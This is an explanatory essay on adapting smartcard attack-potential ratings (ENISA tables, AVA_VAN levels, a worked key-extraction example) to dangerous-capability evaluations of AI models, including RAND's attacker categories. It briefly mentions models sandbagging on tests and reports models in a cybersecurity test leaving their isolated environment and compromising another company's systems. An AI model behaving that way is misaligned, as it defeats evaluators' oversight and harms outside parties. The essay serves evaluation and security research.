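# Rating attacker capability for AI dangerous-capability evaluations with smartcard certification methods

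## What smartcard certification and AI dangerous-capability evaluations each measure

A smartcard is a card, or a similar small device, with a chip that stores secrets and uses them without revealing them. Examples include bank cards, electronic passports and SIM cards. Many of these products go through security certification, in which an independent laboratory attacks the product and rates how much effort a successful attack takes. This rating, called the attack potential, is the sum of points for the time, expertise, knowledge, samples and equipment the attack needs. Certifiers compare the total with fixed thresholds to decide how strong an attacker the product resists.

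AI developers have a problem that sounds similar. They test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the help a model gives depends on the user's skill, computing power and access. Attack potential looks like a ready-made way to grade the effort involved. No one appears to have published a complete adaptation, so anyone considering one has to start with what each practice measures.

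### What a smartcard protects, and from whom

The things worth stealing from a smartcard are mostly cryptographic keys and PINs, and how much the theft of a key matters depends on what else the key gives access to. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (ENISA, 2025), the European Union cybersecurity agency's rulebook for rating these attacks, gives two cases. In the first, a card works only online, holds only its own keys, and stops working within days of a reported loss, so an attacker who needs a week to extract the keys gets nothing useful. In the second, the card holds keys that the whole system shares, so blocking one card does not help, and an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile.

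The first case relies on somebody reporting the loss, but often nobody will, because the attacker is the rightful holder. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists tachograph cards, which record a lorry driver's hours, among the smartcard products in its annexes. A driver who wants to work longer than the law allows already has the card, can keep it for as long as the attack takes, and has no reason to tell anyone. ENISA's rules account for this by assuming that attackers buy or otherwise obtain their samples and have unlimited time to analyse or modify them. With no guard or network administrator nearby, the chip itself has to resist people who can measure its power consumption, shine lasers at it or take it apart.

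### Who takes part in certification

Smartcard certification uses Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products and government-recognised bodies certify them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EUCC, the European Union's own scheme based on the standard.

Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), describes four roles. A sponsor commissions the evaluation, a developer makes the product and supplies the evidence, an evaluator does the testing, and an evaluation authority supervises the work and issues the certificate. One company may be both sponsor and developer, but separate organisations must fill the other two roles, to prevent undue pressure on the result. In the EUCC, the evaluator is an accredited laboratory and the authority is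 a certification body. The European Commission rules out self-assessment.

The developer starts by writing a security target, a document that sets out what the product protects and against which threats. It then gives the laboratory its documentation and, where necessary, its source code. The laboratory looks for attack paths, the complete sequences of steps by which an attacker reaches a protected asset, and proposes a rating for what it finds. It must justify each value, and the developer may challenge the calculation. The developer has a stake in the result because a high score means a difficult attack and a better chance of passing. If the two cannot agree, ENISA gives the certification body the final decision. The published rating is therefore a reasoned judgement that was open to challenge, rather than a physical measurement.

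These rules now have legal force for smartcards. In December 2025 the European Commission listed version 2 of the rulebook as an applicable document for certifications that begin on or after 29 December 2025.

### The AVA_VAN levels and what a certificate claims

Common Criteria grades vulnerability analysis from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Each grade corresponds to an attacker strength, and evaluators "should assume the role of an attacker" of that strength when they try to break in. The table combines the grades in the Common Criteria manual with the European Commission's assurance labels for them.

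| AVA_VAN level | How the laboratory looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product resists | Attacker needed for any remaining weakness | EUCC label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search of public sources | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Substantial |
| 2 | Unstructured analysis | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | Substantial |
| 3 | Focused analysis | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | High |
| 4 | Methodical analysis | Moderate | High | High |
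| 5 | Methodical analysis | High | Beyond High | High |

The word "high" describes both an EUCC assurance level and an attacker's potential. An EUCC certificate at assurance level "high" may mean only that the product resists an attacker of Enhanced-Basic potential. Resistance to an attacker of High potential requires AVA_VAN.5. Products also carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, for the evaluation as a whole. Under the packages in Common Criteria (2022), EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, but a developer may substitute AVA_VAN.5 without changing the rest of the package, so two EAL4 products may have been evaluated against attackers of very different potential.

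ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, lists the evidence the laboratory receives at each level. At level 1 it has the security target, the user guidance, the product and any public information. By level 3 it also has the design and part of the implementation, and by level 4 it has the whole implementation. The evidence for level 5 is the same as for level 4. *Scheme Note 11* (2013), from the Swedish certification authority FMV, records that an older version of the standard described the two levels identically except for the attacker's strength, and that the manual in use at the time had no method for level 5. Because level 5 differs from level 4 almost entirely in the attacker's strength, it has no clear meaning until someone defines that attacker.

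Under European law, the European Commission allows certification at levels 4 and 5 only where a product category has its own approved evaluation method, with a narrow exception that needs a national authority's consent. Smartcards qualify because the smartcard community wrote such a method. I think this is useful for people working on AI to know, because it means that even within Common Criteria, the general scale isn't enough on its own at the upper levels.

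A certificate means that the laboratory found no workable attack within reach of an attacker of the stated strength, for the product and environment that the security target describes. The product may still have known weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. According to FMV, evaluators at AVA_VAN.2 do not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more, so a buyer cannot learn from that certificate whether the product would resist them. A certificate also covers only the exact product tested and normally lasts five years at most. Developers must promise the European Commission's certifiers that what they sell is "strictly identical" to that product.

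### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It distinguishes the evaluation, which is a structured test, from the assessment, which adds expert analysis of what the results imply for risk. Both start from threat modelling, which means working out with specialists how a particular harm might happen and what obstacles stand in its way.

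For example, experts may believe that novices who want to cause biological harm would fail mainly because they cannot carry out practical laboratory work. Evaluators can then test whether a model removes that obstacle. A cheap test compares the model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model that the developer judged safe. A more direct test gives novices a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work, some with the model and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups is the model's uplift.

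A poor result in such a test is hard to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, refuse to share it, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may also have prompted it badly. Testers try to rule out the last three explanations through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, extra computation or further training to get the model to show what it can do. Too little elicitation leads them to underestimate the model, an error called under-elicitation. This is a serious concern because, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes, model performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise.

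Safeguards are measures that stop users from obtaining harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Developers often want to know what a model could do without them, so that they can judge how strong the safeguards need to be. The Frontier Model Forum therefore does not cover methods for testing new safeguards, though some companies' policies call for a second assessment once the safeguards are in place.

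A smartcard laboratory measures how well a card protects a key already known to be worth stealing, while a capability evaluator often sets a model's safeguards aside to measure what the model can do without them. This complicates the comparison, because the closest AI counterpart to a smartcard attack may well be a test of safeguards, and the proposal is mostly about capability.

### Which actor the evaluators imitate

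In the biology example, suppose the model gives sound advice only to people who describe their problem in professional terms. Evaluators who play a novice will find little to worry about, while those who play a trained biologist will find a capable assistant, though perhaps one the biologist hardly needed. Both results are correct, but they are of little use unless the evaluators state which actor each one applies to.

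CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes an actor's capability as a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as expertise, money, staff or equipment. A model may supply some of the missing rungs, so the same model can pose very different risks when used by a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state. Developers' policies already take the actor into account to some extent. For example, one capability threshold that the Frontier Model Forum cites concerns help for people "with basic technical backgrounds", which specifies the actor as well as the harm.

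Similarly, in certification, a security target may state the assumed attacker's strength in a single word or, as Common Criteria's manual allows, specify the individual factors, for example experts with access to specialised equipment. But AI evaluators, unlike smartcard evaluators, sometimes have to ask whether the product they are testing is itself the attacker. An outside actor's skill or patience does not explain one such case. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

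### The case for adaptation as seven premises

The argument for applying attack potential to AI depends on at least seven premises. The list is a reconstruction, and no single author has published the argument. Later sections test the premises in turn.

1. Both fields rate the same kind of thing. The smartcard score describes the effort behind a particular attack on a particular product. An AI version would have to describe the effort behind obtaining a harmful capability, and then say something about which actors could manage it.

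2. Expertise and time can be graded. Smartcard evaluators sort attackers into steps from layman to expert and sort attacks into bands of hours, weeks and months. Evaluators of AI models would need steps that different testers apply in the same way, even though the model itself may supply part of the expertise.

3. Compute can be graded as equipment is. ENISA sorts equipment chiefly by purchase price. Computing power would need a comparable scale, one that separates actors who can afford an attack from those who cannot.

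4. Access can be graded. A smartcard attacker may need many samples, confidential design documents or a special copy of the product with some protections off. The AI equivalents run from an ordinary user account to possession of the model's parameters, and a rating would have to put them in order.

5. The points add up, and the table can be recalibrated. Adding points assumes that more of one factor can stand in for less of another. There is some precedent for moving the table, since ENISA replaces the general Common Criteria values with its own for smartcards. That was a move between two kinds of IT product, however, and a language model is a good deal further away.

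6. A rating lasts long enough to be useful. ETSI warns developers that a system that resists a High attacker at release may later resist only a Basic one, as others refine and distribute the attack. AI models add a difficulty of their own, because users can give a released model new tools, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download.

7. Evaluators find the cheapest attack. A score for an expensive route says little if a cheap one exists. Yet ENISA expects evaluators to spend no more than about three months attacking a product, and the smartcard industry association Eurosmart (2019) describes laboratories rating attack paths once the time for testing has run out. What they rate is the cheapest attack they found within the budget.

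Some of these premises can fail without defeating the whole idea. If compute proves too hard to grade, for instance, a rating could still cover expertise and access. A failure of the first premise would be much worse, because the points would then not describe a common quantity. The search for the easiest attack raises a different problem, because its errors tend to make attacks look harder than they are. A laboratory that misses an easy attack overrates the card's resistance, and testers who fail to elicit a model's full capability overrate the effort a harmful user would need.

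## How the smartcard attack rating developed and how it is calculated

Under the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which European governments published in 1991, evaluators rated the strength of a product's security mechanisms as basic, medium or high, based on the expertise, opportunity and resources an attacker would need. Smartcard laboratories now give similar factors numerical scores, which ITSEC did not require.

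### Why ITSEC suited smartcards badly

Reid and Looi (2000), in *Making Sense of Smart Card Security Certifications*, traced much of the trouble to how ITSEC treated time. Evaluators counted the time needed to perform an attack but left out "study time". An attacker may spend a lot of time and money reverse engineering a few smartcards, then design a simple attack that takes seconds on any other card of the same type. An evaluator who treated the reverse engineering as study would rate the card basic, while one who treated it as part of the attack might rate the same card high.

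ITSEC was written mainly with networked computers in mind. Taking longer over an attack raises the risk of discovery on a network, but not when the attacker is working on a smartcard in private.

Reid and Looi also surveyed nine certifications of banking cards. Five used ITSEC, and all five claimed high strength. But two of these excluded the chip itself, two covered the card only up to the testing of the chip, before any customer had the card, and one covered only a narrow set of functions such as memory encryption. A card issuer could therefore learn very little from the claim of high strength about how well the card would resist a criminal's attack.

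Common Criteria grew out of an effort to merge the European and North American schemes. It dealt with the study-time problem by counting the time an attacker needs to identify an attack. Reid and Looi thought its more detailed guidance might also make the ratings less subjective.

### The smartcard industry writes its own table

The Common Criteria guidance had to serve every kind of IT product, so an informal group called the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI) wrote a separate rating table for smartcards. Chip makers, card makers, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers took part. Merle, speaking for the group in 2006, explained in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* that smartcards needed separate treatment because researchers attack them intensively, the techniques change very quickly, and a powerful attack is not necessarily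 costly. The group also wanted different laboratories to reach comparable results.

Merle, then technical manager of a French evaluation laboratory, described the table as the result of years of use. The group had also worked through many examples to check how the table rated standard attacks. This suggests that the points came from practitioners' agreement about familiar attacks rather than from measurements of what real attackers spend.

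ISCI's work on attacks later moved to the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS). JIL, the Joint Interpretation Library, is the shared guidance of SOG-IS, a group of European government authorities that deal with security certification. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, JHAS is now an industry-led group that Eurosmart operates, with members from certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users. Its director comes from the chip maker STMicroelectronics. So companies whose products must pass the test help write the scoring rules, although the authorities that issue the certificates are also members.

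### What changed between version 1.0 and today

The version history in Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) begins with version 1.1 of July 2002, which had the same content as version 1.0. Version 2.1 followed in April 2006 with several changes to the tables, and Common Criteria made it mandatory for smartcard evaluations. The table below compares the points in Merle's slides with those of 2013 and those in force now. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for finding the attack and the second for repeating it.

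| Part of the table | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 (2006) | Version 2.9 (2013) | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time | One to three months: 5, 8 | Over one month: 5, 8 | Unchanged | Over four months: 6, 10 |
| Highest expertise | Expert: 5, 4 | Multiple expert: 7, 6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Most secret knowledge | Critical: 6, 5 | Very critical hardware design: 9, none | Unchanged | Critical+: 9, not practical |
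| Steps for samples | Under 10, under 100, over 100 | Unchanged | Adds under 30: 1, 2 | Unchanged |
| Highest equipment | Bespoke: 5, 6 | Multiple bespoke: 7, 8 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Open samples | No such factor | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | Unchanged | 0, 2, 5 or 9 |
| Lowest passing band | 16–24 | 16–24 | 16–20 and 21–24 | Unchanged |

"Multiple expert" applies to attacks that need experts in clearly different fields, such as hardware and cryptography. "Multiple bespoke" applies to attacks whose separate steps need different kinds of very expensive or specially made equipment. The new top level for knowledge covers a chip's full hardware design, which is of little use to a thief without the developer's specialised software.

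Open samples, the special copies with some protections off, help the evaluator work faster, but a real attacker may be unable to get one. The evaluator therefore calculates one score with the sample, including the extra points from the open-samples factor, and another for an attacker without it. In most cases the lower score counts.

Version 2.0 also removed the three-month limit on time. Merle stressed that the relevant time is the attacker's, not the evaluator's. A laboratory that has a few months for an evaluation can therefore conclude that a real attack would take longer.

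The group added these levels without changing the thresholds, so some attacks gained points without becoming harder. An attack that needed experts in two fields and two kinds of bespoke equipment earned 9 points for expertise and 11 for equipment under version 1.0, but 13 and 15 under version 2.0. This eight-point increase is larger than the whole Moderate band, which runs from 25 to 30. There is a reasonable case for the change, since two specialists are harder to assemble than one. But it also made products look more resistant to the same attacks, so scores from before and after 2006 are not quite comparable.

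At least one later change hurt the developer. An attack that needs 20 samples earned six points under version 2.0, because it fell in the step for fewer than 100 samples. After the group added a step for fewer than 30, the same attack earned only three points.

Version 3 of Common Criteria added a new grade, Enhanced-Basic, so the smartcard group split its band of 16 to 24 points in two. Version 3.1 dropped the distinction between finding an attack and repeating it. The smartcard group kept the distinction, and in December 2007 it stated explicitly that evaluators must add the points for finding the attack to the points for repeating it.

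### The version now in force

The industry's document went through further versions, including version 3.1 in June 2020, a predecessor of the text that ENISA now publishes. ENISA wrote an edition for the EUCC in October 2022, and the European Commission adopted a revised version in January 2024. Version 2 of the EUCC edition, dated February 2025, follows version 3.2.1 of the industry's text, from February 2024. ENISA says the changes in version 2 clarify who may access the most secret design information and add a reference to a new document on products built from certified parts.

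Version 2 has been legally binding since the end of December 2025 under a European Commission regulation, although copies from February 2025 carry a notice that the text is not yet final or legally binding. A committee of national authorities endorsed the text in March 2025, and the Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) was open for comment from August to October. The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 December. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the agency's web page for the document, now lists a final copy of version 2 as the applicable one.

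The new version also applies to new reassessments and re-evaluations of certified products. Certifications already under way may continue under the earlier version, so laboratories may use both for a time.

### How evaluators calculate the score

Evaluators divide an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, an attacker finds an attack, builds any equipment needed, and shows for the first time that the attack works. This phase ends with a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. In the exploitation phase, an attacker follows the script to repeat the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes that a different attacker carries out this second phase.

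The smartcard industry keeps the phases separate because people who rely on certificates need to know how much effort an attack will take once someone has published it online. ENISA acknowledges that full sharing is a worst-case assumption, since rival criminal organisations may keep their methods to themselves. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), from GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and devices, also adopts the JHAS method and lists the separate phases among its differences from the general Common Criteria method.

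For each phase, the evaluator picks one level per factor from this table. "High" in a points column means the product receives a High rating for this attack, regardless of the other points.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Elapsed time | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| Elapsed time | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| Elapsed time | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
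| Elapsed time | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| Elapsed time | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Elapsed time | Not practical | High | High |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| Product knowledge | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Product knowledge | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| Product knowledge | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| Product knowledge | Critical | 6 | 5 |
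| Product knowledge | Critical+ | 9 | High |
| Product knowledge | Not practical | High | High |
| Access to samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Access to samples | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| Access to samples | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Access to samples | Not practical | High | High |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
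| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open or known-secret samples | Public or not required | 0 | Not allowed |
| Open or known-secret samples | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| Open or known-secret samples | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| Open or known-secret samples | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |
| Open or known-secret samples | Not practical (known secrets only) | High | Not allowed |

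The final score is the sum of the identification and exploitation points. Evaluators score the attack path as a whole, not each step separately. If the steps need different levels of expertise, knowledge or equipment, evaluators normally use the highest level.

ENISA adds one point when an attack needs several similar sets of specialised equipment, and counts clearly different sets as bespoke. Hard-to-remove chip packaging can add up to two points for identification and four for exploitation if the developer has declared the packaging part of the product. ENISA also says that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate, which is more a check on the result than a step in the calculation. Evaluators may use the row for more than four months only if measurements or analysis support the longer estimate, not on the basis of intuition or a lucky success in the laboratory.

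The same kind of difficulty can earn different points in the two columns. Time, samples and equipment earn more points in exploitation than in identification, while advanced expertise and secret knowledge earn fewer. A developer who makes each repetition of an attack take over a month gains eight points, compared with five for making the discovery take that long. This fits the industry's worry about published scripts. Time alone can't put a product in the top band, though, because an attack that takes over four months in both phases earns only 16 points for time.

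Products that share a secret are at a serious disadvantage. If the first attacker extracts a master key that is the same in every copy, the script can include the key, and ENISA generally allows no exploitation points. The whole score must then come from identification. Leaving aside open samples and packaging, the highest values in the identification column add up to 32, so reaching the 31 points for a High rating would take close to the maximum on every factor.

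### When an attack is "not practical"

A "not practical" entry replaces the whole sum with a High rating. For time, ENISA uses the general Common Criteria definition, under which an attack is not practical if nobody could exploit it within a timescale useful to an attacker. Whether an attack meets this definition depends on the system around the card, such as whether the issuer can block a lost card in time. Where evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long issuers keep a generation of cards before replacing it.

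For samples, there is a formula based on *n*, the number of copies the developer expects to make. An attack becomes not practical once the number of samples it needs reaches the lower of two limits:

- for identification, 2,000 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), rounded down
- for exploitation, 500 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), rounded down

For a product made in 20,000 copies, ENISA calculates limits of 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation, which correspond to using base-10 logarithms in the formula. Above about 55,000 copies, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 are always lower than the formula's limits. The formula therefore matters mostly for small production runs, where an attacker would have to obtain a noticeable share of all the cards made.

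Information can also be impractical to obtain if the developer keeps it only on highly secured systems. A sample with known secrets is likewise impractical to obtain if the chip generates its keys internally, because then even the developer cannot learn them.

### From points to a rating

ENISA converts the total into a rating using fixed bands. The last column below adds the highest AVA_VAN level that a product can meet if the easiest attack on it falls in that band. AVA_VAN is the Common Criteria grade for the strength of the assumed attacker.

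| Points | The product resists attackers of this potential | Highest AVA_VAN level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 and above | High | 5 |

The names describe the attackers who fail, so an attack that scores 27 points takes someone of more than Moderate potential.

The product has to resist every attacker of the stated strength, so the result depends on the easiest attack that works. A card does not reach AVA_VAN.5 if nine attacks on it each require 40 points of effort and a tenth requires 26.

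### An example: extracting an AES key

*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) gives a short example. Thiebeauld was chief executive of eShard, which works on data protection in mobile and connected devices. In the example, an attacker extracts a complete key for AES, a standard encryption method, from a secure element, which is a chip built to protect secrets. The attacker uses correlation power analysis, which works because a chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it is processing. Statistical analysis of many measurements can link those variations to the key.

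| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month | 3 | Under one day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 17 | | 9 |

The figures on the slide are correct. The two phases score 17 and 9 points, for a total of 26, and every entry has the same value in the table now in force. Thiebeauld compares this total with the required 31, the threshold for High, which leaves the chip five points short. It would fail at AVA_VAN.5, but this attack alone would not stop it from passing at AVA_VAN.4.

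Most of the entries are easy to understand using ENISA's definitions. Finding the attack takes weeks because the attacker has to work out what to measure and how to get past the chip's countermeasures. The next attacker can use the script instead of repeating that work, so the time falls to less than a day. Both times still receive three points on the slide, because a day of exploitation earns as much as several weeks of identification.

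The required expertise falls for a similar reason. An expert can devise or adapt an attack, while a proficient attacker can follow a detailed procedure and adjust the settings it describes. In this example, the change lowers the product's rating by three points.

The largest single entry is for knowledge. "Critical" means the first attacker needed information that the developer limits to teams with a strict need to know. The second attacker needs only public information, because ENISA expects the script to include whatever the first attacker learned and does not let evaluators count that knowledge twice.

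The attack needs fewer than 10 samples in each phase, which scores no points. Power measurements usually don't damage the card, so the attacker can keep using the same one. Equipment scores points in both phases because the second attacker still needs the measuring instruments, even with instructions that specify which ones to use.

The example has no row for open samples. If the laboratory had used a card with a key it already knew, it would have had to compare two calculations before deciding on a score.

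Small changes to the example show how much the result depends on particular judgements. If the first attacker had needed only public information, the score would drop from 26 to 20 and the rating from Moderate to Basic, although the chip would be just as hard to measure. Six of the 26 points therefore reflect how well the developer guards its documents. If better countermeasures made each repetition take more than a month, exploitation time would earn eight points instead of three, bringing the total to exactly 31.

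If the extracted key were a master key shared by every chip, the nine exploitation points would no longer count, and the remaining 17 would put the product in the Basic band. The technical work would be the same, but the key would be useful against every card in the system.

### How the parties settle a rating

Thiebeauld's slides include a risk manager alongside the developer, the laboratory and the certification body. The risk manager, who might work for the organisation that will rely on the cards, states the security requirements. The certification body checks that the laboratory followed the method and kept up with current attacks.

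The laboratory first agrees with the certification body on which attacks to try. ENISA publishes a catalogue of attack methods that the laboratory must at least consider, and encourages it to look for new ones. The laboratory doesn't have to complete every experiment. For example, if it recovers part of a key, it may work out how an attacker would obtain the rest, provided that the full attack is realistic. It will often estimate the exploitation values instead of repeating the attack on a fresh card.

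The laboratory then justifies its values in the evaluation report. The values must describe how difficult the attack would be for somebody outside the laboratory. This is hard to judge because a laboratory that has tested many similar cards already has procedures and software that an outsider would have to develop. ENISA tells laboratories to separate the difficulty for an outsider from the difficulty for themselves, and lets them decide borderline questions about expertise case by case.

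Suppose the laboratory measured part of an attack and calculated that the rest would take three weeks, but the developer says three months. ENISA then requires further tests, even if the laboratory's reasoning is solid. The laboratory must inform the certification body and account for the extra tests separately, so that they do not take time away from testing other attacks. If the parties still disagree, the certification body decides.

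The procedure gives the developer a fair chance to argue for the higher numbers it wants, but no one taking part has an equally direct interest in arguing for lower ones. The certification body has to make that case, and it can do so only if it knows how other laboratories have rated similar attacks.

Past examples are meant to help with this. Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* presented a set of worked ratings on behalf of JHAS. To protect the hardware developers' property, the group used theoretical designs with publicly known countermeasures. Evaluators may refer to these ratings, but they still have to demonstrate that an attack works on the product they are evaluating. ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies for more detailed examples.

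The points table is public, but some of the experience evaluators use to apply it is not, so anyone who copied the table for another field would get the numbers without that experience. Thiebeauld says the rating is an effective tool but needs committees of technical experts to maintain it, and that in 2015 no such committee was active outside secure chips and terminals. Even with a committee in place, Thiebeauld says only that experts can now speak "(almost) the same language".

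## Rating an attack and rating an actor

When a smartcard laboratory scores an attack at 26 points, it describes the work involved without specifying who might do it. People who write AI safety frameworks usually start by naming a type of actor, such as a novice or a well-funded state, and then ask how much more that actor could do with a model.

The first premise of the case for adaptation, that both fields rate the same kind of thing, is literally false because smartcard certification rates attacks and AI evaluations rate actors. It could still hold in a looser sense if there were a reliable way to convert one kind of rating into the other.

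### What an attack requires and what an actor has

Common Criteria uses the term "attack potential" for both the effort an attack needs and the strength of an attacker, so the two are easy to confuse. Under the smartcard rules, an attacker of Moderate potential is someone who can carry out attacks rated up to 24 points but not those rated 25 or higher. That definition is enough for a certification body to decide whether a card passes, but a bank that wants to know whether a particular gang could carry out a 26-point attack has to look at what the points were given for.

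Suppose finding one attack takes an expert with no special equipment, and finding another takes a proficient attacker with specialised equipment. ENISA's table gives both five points. But an expert with no money might manage only the first attack, and a well-funded hobbyist only the second. The total therefore can't be used to tell who could carry out an attack. That requires describing the actor in the same terms as the attack and comparing the two factor by factor.

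*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, grades AI misusers on six attributes: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and Zhang keeps the six grades separate instead of adding them up.

Two of Zhang's examples show why. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone and has months to prepare and access to a university laboratory, but less than $1,000 and little experience of AI. The other is a criminal group of five with better AI skills and at least $50,000, but less knowledge of the field and no more than a week. Both might be called "moderately capable actors", yet Zhang would test a model differently for each. The researcher already has the knowledge, so evaluators should test whether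 the model helps with planning. The criminals are more likely to need the model to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Zhang's attributes only partly match the smartcard factors. Both include rough equivalents of time, expertise and equipment, but Zhang has no separate attribute for secret knowledge of the product, which can be worth nine points in a smartcard rating. Zhang also covers how well a group is organised, which has no row in the smartcard table.

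Even a good match between the factors would leave out some things, such as what the actor already owns. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on how to stop thieves from copying a model's parameters, makes this point. An analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over the Chrome browser, but a state that maintains a stock of such tools pays much less for each additional attack. The smartcard method gives separate points for repeating an attack, but these capture only part of this difference because they go into the same total.

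An actor who is able to carry out an attack may also not try. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that to assess risk, analysts have to study whether and how attackers adopt a model as well as measure its capabilities. Smartcard evaluators can mostly ignore attackers' choices, because they only have to show that the card would withstand an attacker who tried.

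### RAND's operational capacity categories

The best-known actor tiers in AI security are the five operational capacity categories that RAND defined in its 2024 report. The table summarises the definitions as they appear in a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Infrastructure and access |
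|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
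| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from a variety of relevant professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

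Strictly speaking, these are categories of operation. A capable group of hackers falls into OC2 when it attacks targets largely at random, and may reach OC3 when it puts its full effort into a single target. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. A developer who wants to know whether its model is safe from states therefore has to guess how much a state would want the model.

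RAND deliberately combined funding, expertise, headcount, access and infrastructure into one scale, on which each category includes the capacities of the categories below it. Insiders are hard to place on this scale. A disgruntled researcher may have little money and no hacking experience, but can already open files that an outside gang would spend months trying to reach. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together because defending against either takes a comparable investment, so this part of the scale depends on the cost of defence as well as the attacker's resources.

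Some of the differences between these categories would barely change an attack's score on the smartcard table. The table has no row for the number of people, and its time steps end at "over four months". An operation with 1,000 people and a billion dollars could score about the same as a small team of specialists with a well-equipped laboratory. This matters little for smartcards, which only have to reach the top band, but the differences within that band may be what matters to AI developers who worry about states.

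### How RAND estimated each category's chance of success

RAND listed 38 types of attack on an AI company, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It estimated how likely an operation in each of its five categories would be to succeed with each type of attack, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each of the 190 estimates links an attack to an actor.

To make sure that everyone was estimating the same thing, RAND gave the experts detailed definitions:

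- The score is for a single operation. If many groups try, the chance that one of them succeeds is higher.
- The target is an average technology company with only basic security, except that any defence the attack is meant to overcome is in place.
- An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the parameters, even if further steps remain.
- The estimate covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risks.
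- Where a category contains very different actors, the score is for the one best able to carry out the attack.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security staff, security professionals in industry and employees of leading AI companies. The experts gave estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores, then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The published figures are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND disregarded opinions contradicted by known cases, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done.

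The experts judged the chance of success directly, which is quite different from how a smartcard rating works. They did not first estimate what an attack requires, such as six months and a certain machine, and then check which categories of attacker have both. Their scores cover willingness and existing infrastructure, which the smartcard table leaves out, but an outsider who disagrees with a score of 3 has no component values to challenge.

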